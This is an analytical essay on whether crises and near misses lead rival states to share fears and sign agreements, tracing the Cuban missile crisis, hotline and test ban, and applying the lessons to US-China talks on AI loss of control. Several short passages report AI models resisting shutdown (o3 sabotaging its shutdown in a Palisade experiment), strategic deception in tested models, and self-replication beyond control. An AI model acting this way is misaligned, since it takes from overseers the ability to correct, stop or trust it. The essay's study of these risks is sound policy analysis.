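# Crises and near misses as the source of shared fear between rival states, from the Cuban missile crisis to AI

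## What it takes for rivals to share a fear

Rival states sometimes agree to limit a danger that threatens them both, and historians and political scientists disagree about why. The best-known case followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They had negotiated for years before the crisis and signed almost nothing. Within ten months of it, they had signed two agreements, one setting up an emergency communications link between Washington and Moscow and the other banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. One common reading is that rivals act together on a danger only after living through it. This reading matters again because the United States and China are both building AI systems that some researchers fear people may one day be unable to control.

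The failures before 1962 happened even though American presidents had been told how destructive a nuclear war would be. Each year from 1957 to 1963, a small, secret body of the National Security Council, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, estimated for the president what such a war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries. The 1958 report assumed a Soviet surprise attack with 553 nuclear weapons and estimated that it would kill fifty million of 179 million Americans. At President John F. Kennedy's first briefing, on 20 July 1961, the estimates were 48 to 71 million dead in the United States and, after a month, 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. Kennedy said "And we call ourselves the human race" to Dean Rusk, his secretary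 of state, possibly after this meeting.

Soviet leaders had received a similar warning seven years earlier. In March 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb programme, and three other senior physicists drafted an article arguing that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe. The draft went to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, and someone in the leadership, presumably Khrushchev or the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, vetoed its publication. The physicist Yuri Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe the episode in a 1994 article for the Cold War International History Project, and conclude that understanding the danger made the confrontation worse and that only the Cuban missile crisis sobered the two sides. They do not test this conclusion, and some of their evidence points the other way. They credit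 the physicists with helping to move Soviet doctrine, by 1956, away from the belief that war was inevitable, and perhaps with influencing Khrushchev's decision to stop nuclear tests in 1958. But no treaty required that pause, and in October 1961 the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever tested.

### Crises, near misses and what states agree on

A crisis is an open confrontation in which leaders on both sides believe that war may be close. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, whether or not anyone noticed at the time. The Cuban missile crisis was both, but a near miss can also happen without a crisis. A faulty warning computer might bring one country within minutes of launching its missiles without the rival government, or most of its own, knowing. An event that so few people know about can hardly make both rivals afraid.

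Arms control means agreed limits on the testing, number, type or use of weapons. A risk-reduction measure lowers the chance of war by accident or misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Examples include advance notice of missile tests and hotlines, which are permanent direct links between rival governments for use in emergencies. People often treat arms control and risk reduction as the same thing. In a statement on the hotline agreement, the White House (1963) called it both a first step to reduce the risk of accidental war and a step forward in arms control. Steven Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, counts it as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

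Test bans and hotlines seem better treated separately, since they require different amounts of trust. A state that stops testing bombs loses something if its rival cheats. A state that installs a teletype machine loses very little, and can even use the line for threats. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin warned President Lyndon Johnson over the hotline of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Yet the low risk did not guarantee agreement. Miller notes that proposals for such a link had failed as early as 1958. One reason may be that the secret studies mostly assumed a deliberate surprise attack and estimated the deaths. They contained much less on how two governments that both wanted to avoid a war might stumble into one, which is the problem a hotline addresses.

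For AI the corresponding fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Official definitions differ in how much has to go wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases where people passively cede control and no AI system resists them.

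An AI agent that evaded its operators for a weekend might therefore meet the European wording but fall far short of the stricter one, so two governments could watch the same incident and disagree about whether what they feared had nearly happened. Experts also disagree about whether it can happen at all, whereas in 1960 both Washington and Moscow knew that hydrogen bombs worked. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous ones.

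### Seeing a danger and knowing that the rival sees it

A danger can threaten two rivals equally even if they don't share a fear of it. Each side may see the danger without knowing what the other thinks, which philosophers call, slightly misleadingly, mutual knowledge. Each side may also know that the other sees it. Or the fear may be common knowledge, meaning that each side has it, knows that the other has it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

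Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari illustrate the difference in *Common Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) with a class waiting for its instructor. Every student has learned privately that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, and knows that everyone knows that, and so on.

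A secret assessment resembles the private tip. The cover of the National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* bears the words "Copy No. 1 of 3 copies". Kennedy ordered that even the purpose of the 1961 briefing stay secret. A magazine article mentioned the briefing that November, but historians knew nothing of the subcommittee's work until the 1980s and 1990s. Soviet leaders therefore had little chance of seeing an American president's dismay at such a document. Even a full leak might not have reassured them, because they could have read the reports as evidence of intent to attack rather than of fear. The 1958 report prompted President Dwight Eisenhower to order the targeting study that led to the first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, and one scenario in the 1962 report had the United States striking first.

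Open statements conveyed fear somewhat better, though not for long. On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, then head of the Soviet government, said in a speech that a new war would mean the end of world civilization. TIME's *The Cold War* reported the remark and added that it was news to the Russians, so an attentive American could now know that at least one Soviet leader saw the danger. But Malenkov's rivals attacked him for the remark, and in April he publicly retracted it, predicting instead that an atomic war would bring down capitalism. Moscow also distrusted American statements. In December 1953 Eisenhower had warned the United Nations that nuclear weapons threatened humanity, and had proposed a shared pool of nuclear material for peaceful use. Kurchatov and his colleagues dismissed the proposal as a device to disorient world opinion, in the same draft in which they foresaw the end of all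 life.

An event that both sides witness is harder to dismiss as a manoeuvre. According to Vanderschraaf and Sillari, a public event creates common knowledge when everyone perceives it, everyone can draw the same conclusion from it, and everyone knows this about the others. One event can therefore make each side recognise the danger, know that its rival recognises it too, know that the rival knows this, and so on. The event is public enough if both leaderships go through it and each can see the other doing so, even if it is not televised. The process fails if one side misses the event or suspects that the other has drawn a different lesson. A frank conversation, face to face or by telephone, also creates common knowledge, at least between the people having it.

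People may not need strict common knowledge to coordinate. The economist Ariel Rubinstein imagined two friends choosing between two branches of a restaurant, one of them risky because it is a bad place to turn up alone. Only one friend knows when the risky branch is the right choice. She tells the other by e-mail, the other's computer confirms receipt, her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Rubinstein proved that perfectly rational friends would choose the safe branch however many confirmations had got through. Few people would still do so after seventeen confirmations. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who doubts that people ever attain common knowledge, argues that they coordinate anyway because they do not assume one another to be perfectly rational.

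Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with probability. Under what they call common p-belief, each side believes with probability at least p that the danger is real, believes with probability at least p that both sides believe this, and so on. If p is high enough, the two sides can coordinate almost as well as they could with common knowledge. This is surely a more realistic standard for governments, though it leaves open how high p must be.

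### An illustration in numbers

In an invented example, two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. A side that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a side that holds back while the other races gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back gets A 4q on average, which is more than 3 only when q is above 75%. At 70%, A does better on average by racing, even though both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race.

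Suppose that B will hold back only if it sees the danger and trusts A enough to take the risk. A thinks there is a 90% chance that B sees the danger and a 70% chance that, if it does, it will trust A enough. The chance that both conditions are met is 63%, which is too low for A, so A races. A public shock that both sides witness might raise the two estimates to 98% and 90%. The chance of both would then be 88%, which is high enough for A to hold back.

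| Situation | B sees the danger | B then trusts A enough | B holds back | Value of restraint to A | A's choice (racing pays 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shock | 90% | 70% | 63% | 2.52 | Race |
| After a shock both witness | 98% | 90% | 88% | 3.53 | Hold back |
| After a shock that B blames on A | 98% | 60% | 59% | 2.35 | Race |

Most of the improvement comes from trust. If the trust figure stayed at 70%, A would race even if it were certain that B saw the danger. This is why blame matters so much. If B blames A for a shock, the shock may convince B of the danger but still lower the trust figure, leaving the two further from restraint than if nothing had happened.

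The 1950s offer a rough parallel. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower and the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, agreed in private that a war with hydrogen bombs would be a disaster. Their conversation brought the danger about as close to common knowledge between them as talking can. Khrushchev recalled learning at the summit that his enemies were as afraid of him as he was of them. No arms control agreement followed, and in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them. Smirnov and Zubok report that Khrushchev and his supporters were proud of the result. A state that knows its rival is afraid can also exploit that fear. Rusk had much the same worry in September 1963, when he argued that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one would be tempted to push the other too far.

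The analysis so far has held the payoffs fixed, but in practice they change too. If A's advisers persuaded it that racing was worth 3.6, the threshold would rise to 90%, and the 88% after the shock would no longer be enough. If racing were worth more than 4, no amount of trust would be enough. The American studies are relevant here because several were less discouraging than their casualty figures suggest. The 1958 report concluded that the United States would be the stronger side after the war, and the August 1962 report reached a similar conclusion. In 1963 the subcommittee found for the first time that neither side would have an advantage, which led Kennedy to speak of a nuclear stalemate. According to the National Security Archive, he heard that briefing on 12 September 1963, after his government had signed the hotline agreement and the test ban. The revised estimate therefore cannot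 have produced the agreements, though Kennedy may well have reached the same conclusion on his own much earlier.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss followed by agreements, which is consistent with two different claims but establishes neither. The first is that a near miss is necessary for rivals to agree. A single serious agreement between rivals that did not follow a near miss would refute this. The illustration gives some reason to think such agreements are possible, since patient diplomacy that raised A's trust figure from 70% to 85% would lift the product to just over 76% without any shock. The second claim is that a near miss is sufficient for rivals to agree. A near miss that both sides recognised, but after which they carried on as before, would refute this.

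Each claim also has a weaker version that a single counterexample cannot disprove. A near miss might only make agreement more likely, or bring forward by a few years an agreement that negotiators had largely worked out. Testing these versions requires evidence on how often agreement followed a near miss and whether rivals have agreed on a common danger without one. That evidence has to include near misses that led to no agreement and agreements reached in quiet years, as well as the famous successes.

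## Three views of what brings rivals to agree

Writers fall roughly into three camps. The crisis-first camp believes that rivals act together on a danger only after living through it. The groundwork camp believes that ideas, interests and diplomacy produce agreements, and that a crisis at most affects their timing. Sceptics believe that near misses more often harden rivals, reassure them or go unnoticed than bring them together. Hardly anyone holds one of these views in its pure form, and some of the best-known writers concede a good deal to another camp.

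### The crisis-first view

The political scientist Joseph Nye supplied much of the vocabulary. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) argued that Washington and Moscow had learned as well as competed, at a time when scholars mostly explained their relations by the balance of power. He traced this learning in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of deterrent forces. Learning could be simple, when a government found better means to the same ends, or complex, when it revised the ends. It could also support what political scientists call a regime, a set of rules and expectations that states follow in one area while they compete in others.

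Of the five areas, control is probably the one where governments learn most from a crisis. A government can measure a bomb's blast on a test range, but it discovers mainly in an emergency how late its messages arrive or how loosely its commanders follow orders. However, Nye (2011) wrote in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* that governments learn slowly "from knowledge, study, and experience", not from experience alone. He also thought that learning shaped regimes and that regimes, once in place, affected what the two sides learned. If so, some of the understanding that people credit to the Cuban missile crisis may have come from the negotiations after it.

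Michael Cohen, another political scientist, makes a much stronger claim in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015). He argues that knowing how a nuclear war might start "will not suffice" to make a leader cautious. The leader must expect nuclear destruction within hours or days. Cohen concluded that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably behave recklessly until its leaders had frightened themselves.

Cohen's argument rests on laboratory psychology. People who have looked at frightening pictures, of snakes or of the attacks of 11 September 2001, take fewer risks in later choices. The effect is strongest when they believe they have some control over the source of the fear, but not complete control. It is slight when they think they have none, because caution would then be pointless. Cohen expects leaders in a nuclear crisis to believe they have partial control, and afterwards to avoid any policy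 that might bring them back to the brink of nuclear war.

Cohen applies this to three leaders. Khrushchev made nuclear threats for years, and by Cohen's account the confrontations over Berlin never made him fear that war was imminent. Khrushchev did fear it after Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, and told his colleagues, "We started out and then got afraid." He issued no more ultimatums over Berlin and made concessions in the stalled talks on a test ban. Mao Zedong had a similar experience in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That October, after China's leaders had been evacuated from Beijing, its missile forces went on their highest alert because Mao suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators was an ambush. The two countries later agreed on measures to prevent such clashes, and China has not used force there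 since.

The third case is Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who "hardly slept" in late May 2002, when India was threatening to invade. Afterwards he authorised secret talks with India over Kashmir, which both countries claim. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict, more than 4,500 in 2001, had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level by 2012. Cohen argues that nuclear weapons alone cannot explain such reversals, because all three countries had them before and after the change. He admits that American pressure on Musharraf after September 2001 coincided with his fear, so their effects are hard to separate.

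This theory has two difficulties. Fear leaves few direct traces, so Cohen infers it partly from military alerts and even the volume of newspaper coverage, and it is easy to assume fear wherever restraint followed. The theory also concerns one leader's self-restraint, and does not require the rival to be afraid or either of them to sign an agreement. d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, goes further and argues that crises force states to learn mutual accommodation to survive, which results in hotlines and détentes. The Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* contains a similar reading of 1962, in which Kennedy's main lesson was that both sides needed constraints. Weil's (2011) thesis, *Back from the Brink*, weighs Khrushchev's learning against explanations such as the nuclear balance and the Soviet quarrel with China, and concludes that leaders are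 most likely to revise their beliefs after a "formative event".

John Kingdon reached a related conclusion about domestic politics. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why American officials take up some problems and neglect others that are just as serious. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Change becomes possible when the three meet, usually briefly. A disaster can bring them together by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda. Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event.

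Thomas Birkland made the idea more precise in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Congress had argued over an oil spill law for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed one the following year. But Birkland found that hurricanes had much less effect than earthquakes, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers formed an organised community with reforms to propose. So an event can draw attention to a problem without supplying a solution or anyone to push for it. Scientific American's *Threats of War, Chances for Peace* similarly credits Kennedy's political skill with turning the Cuban crisis into the start of arms control.

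These arguments fit together as a sequence. A leader receives a report as one paper among many, and anyone who dislikes its conclusion can dispute its assumptions, shelve it or leave it to a successor. A crisis takes up the leader's whole day and cannot be delegated. If it frightens him and he believes he still has some control, he becomes less willing to run the same risk again. His rival is going through the same crisis, which can make the fear common knowledge between them. For some months afterwards, both are ready to sign what they would earlier have sent back for further review. Psychology offers least support for the step from one frightened leader to two who can see each other's fear, which is the step that matters most for an agreement.

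If this is right, the United States and China will talk about losing control of AI but sign few substantive agreements until an incident frightens the leaders of both countries. Cohen's condition about control limits which incidents would have that effect. A president who concluded that nobody could restrain the system might see no point in caution, while one who heard that engineers had contained it within an hour might never be afraid. A useful warning shot, meaning an AI incident that shows the danger but still allows recovery, would have to fall between these two cases. Khrushchev could also trace his fear to his own decision to send missiles to Cuba, whereas a leader alarmed by an accident in a private company's laboratory has made no comparable decision and may draw no lesson about his own conduct.

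None of this supports deliberately creating a crisis. Cohen himself warns against imposing one on Iran, because a leader who expects to be overthrown will believe he has no control and may then use the weapons.

### The groundwork view

By October 1962 American strategists had been working out a theory of arms control for several years. They were economists, physicists and political scientists, many of them at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force. The political scientist Emanuel Adler, who told their story in a 1992 article in *International Organization*, calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about how some part of the world works and what should be done about it, and whose authority governments accept.

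Their main innovation was to separate arms control from disarmament. Campaigners for disarmament wanted fewer weapons, and ideally none. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), set out three different aims: to make war less likely, to limit the destruction if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. By this standard, two rivals might sensibly agree to keep certain weapons. Missiles that can survive a surprise attack give neither side a reason to strike first, whereas a defence against missiles, which sounds harmless, may tempt its owner to attack first and rely on the defence to stop a weakened reply. Rivals who thought like this could cooperate without much trust and without giving up their quarrel.

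Adler then describes how the ideas reached government. Kennedy appointed several members of the network, including his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Others carried the ideas to Soviet scientists, notably at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs had met since 1957. The Soviet premier, Kosygin, was still unpersuaded in June 1967, when he told President Johnson that missile defences were morally preferable to offensive weapons. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Adler considers this treaty the strategists' main achievement, and no crisis like the Cuban one came just before it.

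Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives Soviet scientists a larger part. He studied how scientists, doctors and campaigners on both sides worked together to change Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. In the centralised Soviet system, few officials could act on a new idea, so most ideas were never adopted, but one that reached the top leader could become policy very quickly. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed that sealed automatic stations, soon known as "black boxes", could help to detect underground tests. The Soviet government took up the idea that winter. The proposal did not lead to a ban on underground tests, but fear of war over Cuba cannot have inspired it.

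People who favour the groundwork view can accept that shocks matter. Peter Haas, who edited the journal issue that carried Adler's article, argued that leaders are most likely to turn to expert networks when a crisis leaves them unsure what to do. This comes close to Kingdon's account of solutions waiting for a problem. The views still differ on what would have happened without the crisis. Adler and Evangelista give reasons to think agreement would have come anyway, perhaps some years later. Cohen's argument implies that it might never have come, because Khrushchev would have kept making threats.

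Some people are now trying to do for AI what the strategists did for nuclear weapons. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which borrows the title of Adler's article, *The emergence of cooperation*, likens the strategists to today's effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. It says that experts who act strategically can greatly influence powerful institutions. In April 2026 three Americans went to Shanghai and Beijing to argue for cooperation on loss of control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) reports that they found a basis for structured dialogue and says that common cause on such risks "is not a concession". Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent at the Institute for Security and Technology, presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts watch for signs of trouble before it becomes a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,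 Mishra and Murphy 2026), a later piece from the same institute, appeared just after a summit in Washington. Its theme is that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

Knight and Singer make a more detailed proposal in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They recommend that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers but keep much of what they find to themselves. Officials could compare ways of organising red teams, which try to break through a model's safety controls, without revealing particular attacks. They could also discuss the filters that companies put around a model, but not the model's inner workings. Knight and Singer cite a Cold War precedent, in which American scientists shared with the Soviet Union methods of preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They say the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed because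 Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and controls on chips.

Their evidence suggests that some ideas have already spread between the United States and China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, tested 18 large language models in seven areas of risk and found signs that several would engage in strategic deception. An official Chinese framework published that September mentions the possibility that AI could replicate itself beyond human control. No disaster had forced the lab to run its tests or Chinese officials to publish the framework.

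Knight and Singer's main historical example is harder to reconcile with their view. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that children inherit and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer present this as proof that shared standards are possible, but China acted after a scandal, which fits the crisis-first view. However, its new rules resembled ones that other countries already had, which suggests that the scandal affected when China acted more than which rules it chose. There is a similar debate about the agreements of 1963.

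For AI, the groundwork view implies that rivals can reach real agreements before any disaster, provided that experts on both sides have first worked out what they fear and what might help. If the view is right, any agreement governments sign after an incident should look much like earlier drafts. Years of well-informed talks in which neither side agreed to give up anything significant would count against the view.

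### The sceptical view

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janet Gross Stein used newly opened documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct two crises, over Cuba in 1962 and during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. They argue that threats meant to deter a rival often provoked it instead, and that each side later drew the lesson from Cuba that suited it. Many American officials and commentators concluded that firmness and superior weapons had made Khrushchev retreat. Many on the Soviet side concluded that inferior weapons had exposed them to humiliation and that they must catch up. The American conclusion was a reason to stay ahead, so together the two lessons encouraged an arms race.

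In Lebow and Stein's account, Kennedy and Khrushchev came to understand each other's fears, which helped them find a way out of the crisis. The trouble came from how others interpreted the outcome. According to a 2012 retrospective in The Moscow Times, the American public thought its country had won, although how much it won, and why, is hard to determine. Cohen supposes that a frightened leader's successors will probably have felt the fear too and will behave similarly. But Lebow and Stein's evidence suggests that successors may instead inherit a story of victory or defeat. Cohen's assumption about successors seems to be the weakest point in his theory, because most agreements have to outlast the people who sign them.

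India and Pakistan are a second example, drawn from the same crisis that Cohen uses. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, find that the two countries drew "different and exaggerated lessons" from the standoff of 2001 and 2002. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani policy, and later developed Cold Start, a doctrine of rapid, limited attacks. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Khan and Jacobs distinguish factual learning, such as what a nuclear explosion does, from inferential learning, such as what nuclear weapons can achieve politically. Rivals can agree on the facts of a crisis and still infer opposite policies from them.

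Some of their evidence fits Cohen's account rather than the sceptics'. They describe a serious effort at peace between 2003 and 2008, though the terrorist attacks in Mumbai undid much of it. They conclude that American intervention helped end nearly all the crises between the two countries. No outside power would have comparable influence over both sides in a crisis between Washington and Beijing.

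Surviving crises can mislead even people who reason sensibly. In an invented example, a minister thinks it equally likely that one crisis in three ends in war or that only one in a hundred does, so she puts the risk in the next crisis at about 17%. Three crises then pass without war. By the ordinary rules of probability, she should now give the more dangerous possibility only a 23% chance, and her estimate for the next crisis falls to just under 9%. Her reasoning is correct, but if one crisis in three really does end in war, she has been lucky, and she cannot learn this from the outcomes alone. To correct her estimate, she would need to know how close each crisis came to war, which governments tend to keep secret. Psychologists have found a similar rise in confidence in experiments on near misses.

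Other sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but deny that this makes an agreement with Beijing worthwhile. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) describe an experiment by the research group Palisade. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is extremely important. (They disclose that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, largely wrote the section containing this passage.) But they want the United States to exercise that control alone, by denying China chips, manufacturing equipment, software and skilled people.

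Dodge and Hochberg give three main reasons. First, American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. Second, China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would favour it. Third, inspectors would have little to count, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a fraudulent e-mail. Dodge and Hochberg also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. In terms of the earlier illustration, they put the chance that the rival will hold back close to zero, and a shared fright would hardly change that.

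The argument is strongest against limits on what each side may build and much weaker against a line for reporting incidents, which, like the hotline, requires little trust. Export controls on chips also won't make the Chinese models that anyone can already download any safer. According to Knight and Singer, American government research found that one such model, released openly by the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models.

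Sceptics would expect an AI incident to lead to a search for someone to blame, and each government to conclude that it needs better AI of its own. Dodge and Hochberg already write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI "is a better one". If the two governments did sign an agreement, sceptics would expect it to require little of either or to favour one side.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

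| Point in dispute | Crisis-first view | Groundwork view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Cuban missile crisis caused | Agreements that the two sides would not otherwise have signed | At most, an earlier date for agreements already under discussion | Modest agreements, and an arms race that each side's lessons encouraged |
| Whether the war scare of 1983 changed policy | Yes, by frightening leaders who had previously felt safe | Little; new leaders, advisers and years of contact did more | Little; too few people noticed, and they disagreed about what it meant |
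| What hidden near misses teach | Nothing, because no leader felt the fear | Something, if specialists learn of them and propose remedies | False confidence, because the safeguards seem to have worked |
| How often agreement comes without a crisis | Rarely | Often | Rarely, and then mostly on matters that cost little |
| Whether both sides would read an AI incident alike | Yes, if it frightened both leaderships | Only if their experts had agreed beforehand what to look for | Probably not; each would blame the other or race harder |

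Some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis would fit all three views, so the dates of the treaties cannot decide between the first two. Each government's positions before October 1962 are more informative because they show how much remained to be settled. The war scare of 1983, when some Soviet officials feared an attack that the West was not planning, is a useful comparison because the two sides were far from equally afraid and the important treaties came years later.

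Hidden near misses are a poor test of the crisis-first view, since its supporters never claimed that an event could frighten leaders who had not heard of it. They test the groundwork view more directly, because that view depends on specialists learning from events that the public never sees. The crisis-first and sceptical views both imply that agreements are rare in quiet years, so counting those agreements cannot distinguish between the two views. They can be distinguished only by the share of crises that led to agreement.

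No historical record settles the question about AI. Two governments that had never discussed loss of control would have to decide during an emergency whether a system had escaped its operators or the rival had launched an attack. Talks are therefore useful even if they produce no treaty, because officials who have already agreed what an escaped system would look like are less likely to mistake one for an attack.

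## What the Cuban missile crisis changed

By the first week of October 1962, before the missile crisis began, American and Soviet diplomats had both proposed draft treaties that provided for quick communication between heads of government, and Kennedy believed that a ban on most nuclear tests was close. Fear over Cuba could therefore explain only the concessions the two sides made later, and something else may explain those better.

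### Letters that came too slowly

On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine because a blockade assumed a state of war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had all argued for an air strike followed by an invasion.

Over the following days Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained largely by letter. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long private letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), proposing that his ships carry no more arms to Cuba and that the United States promise not to invade it. Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay, he wrote. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, but the White House did not have it until 9:15 that evening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*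 attributes the delay to the time needed to translate the letter, send it to the State Department and deliver it from there. Time reported the following spring that other exchanges took as long as seven hours.

Before Kennedy had replied to his first letter, Khrushchev sent a second. *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* also asked the United States to take its missiles out of Turkey, and Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast the demand. Miller describes Kennedy's advisers making decisions on guesses about what Moscow wanted. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and, through his brother Robert, privately promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text reached him. The White House released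 his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., before it reached the US embassy. The *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) is marked 5:03.

The crisis could create a shared fear only if each leader was afraid and saw that the other was too. Their letters come close to showing this. On 26 October Khrushchev told Kennedy he could see that the president was "not devoid of a sense of anxiety for the fate of the world", and compared the two leaders to men pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it. Kennedy wrote on 28 October that he thought they had both been aware that events "could have become unmanageable". In a New Year greeting, *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet head of state, recalled events whose "fatal development" the two sides had averted by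 compromise, and called for efforts to prevent new crises.

Politicians have reasons to write such things. Khrushchev wanted Kennedy to promise not to invade Cuba, and stressing the danger of refusal helped his case. In September he had also warned Kennedy of world war, when the two countries were not yet close to one. The positions the two governments took afterwards, in negotiations already under way, are better evidence of the fear's effects.

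### How the hotline came loose from disarmament

The idea of a hotline was at least four years old when the crisis began. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts on the subject met in Geneva in 1958 without result. That same year, according to Simon and Simon in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, first suggested to American officials that they set up a direct line. Schelling credited *Red Alert*, a novel about accidental nuclear war, with making people see the need. The columnist Tom Clavin (2025) adds in *High-Stakes Hotline* that Gorkin repeatedly pressed both candidates in the 1960 presidential election and confronted Khrushchev during the Soviet leader's visit to the United States. Officials in both countries objected, and the governments did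 not act on the idea.

Governments then took up the idea slowly. The State Department's account, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Hot Line Agreements*, describes the successive drafts. In September 1961 Kennedy's disarmament programme provided only for a commission that might study "failure of communication". The Soviet draft treaty of 15 March 1962 contained nothing on the subject. The American draft of 18 April proposed rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the Secretary-General of the United Nations. On 16 July the Soviet Union amended its draft to propose much the same, along with exchanges of military missions and advance notice of large troop movements.

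So three months before the crisis both governments formally favoured a link. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describe the July measures as adaptations of American proposals, with an addition that would have stopped NATO from holding joint exercises. But both drafts were plans for general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up nearly all their armed forces in stages, and the Soviet Union would not separate the communications link from the rest. The two sides disagreed about inspection, foreign bases and the order in which to destroy weapons, so waiting for agreement on the whole plan might have delayed the link for decades.

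The United States made the first move on 12 December 1962, a little over six weeks after the crisis, when it submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva on reducing the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper listed several measures and offered to adopt them as a group or one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate accepted the proposed communications link "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament". Miller reports that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis.

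Clemens and Griffiths found no "immediate or dramatic shifts" in Soviet positions on disarmament or the test ban after the October crisis. They also show that the Soviet government had begun to separate smaller measures from general disarmament before the crisis. In late August 1962 it seemed to stop making a partial test ban depend on general disarmament, although its delegate reaffirmed the old position a week later. A reader who favours the groundwork view could therefore see the April decision as a further step in a direction Soviet policy was already taking.

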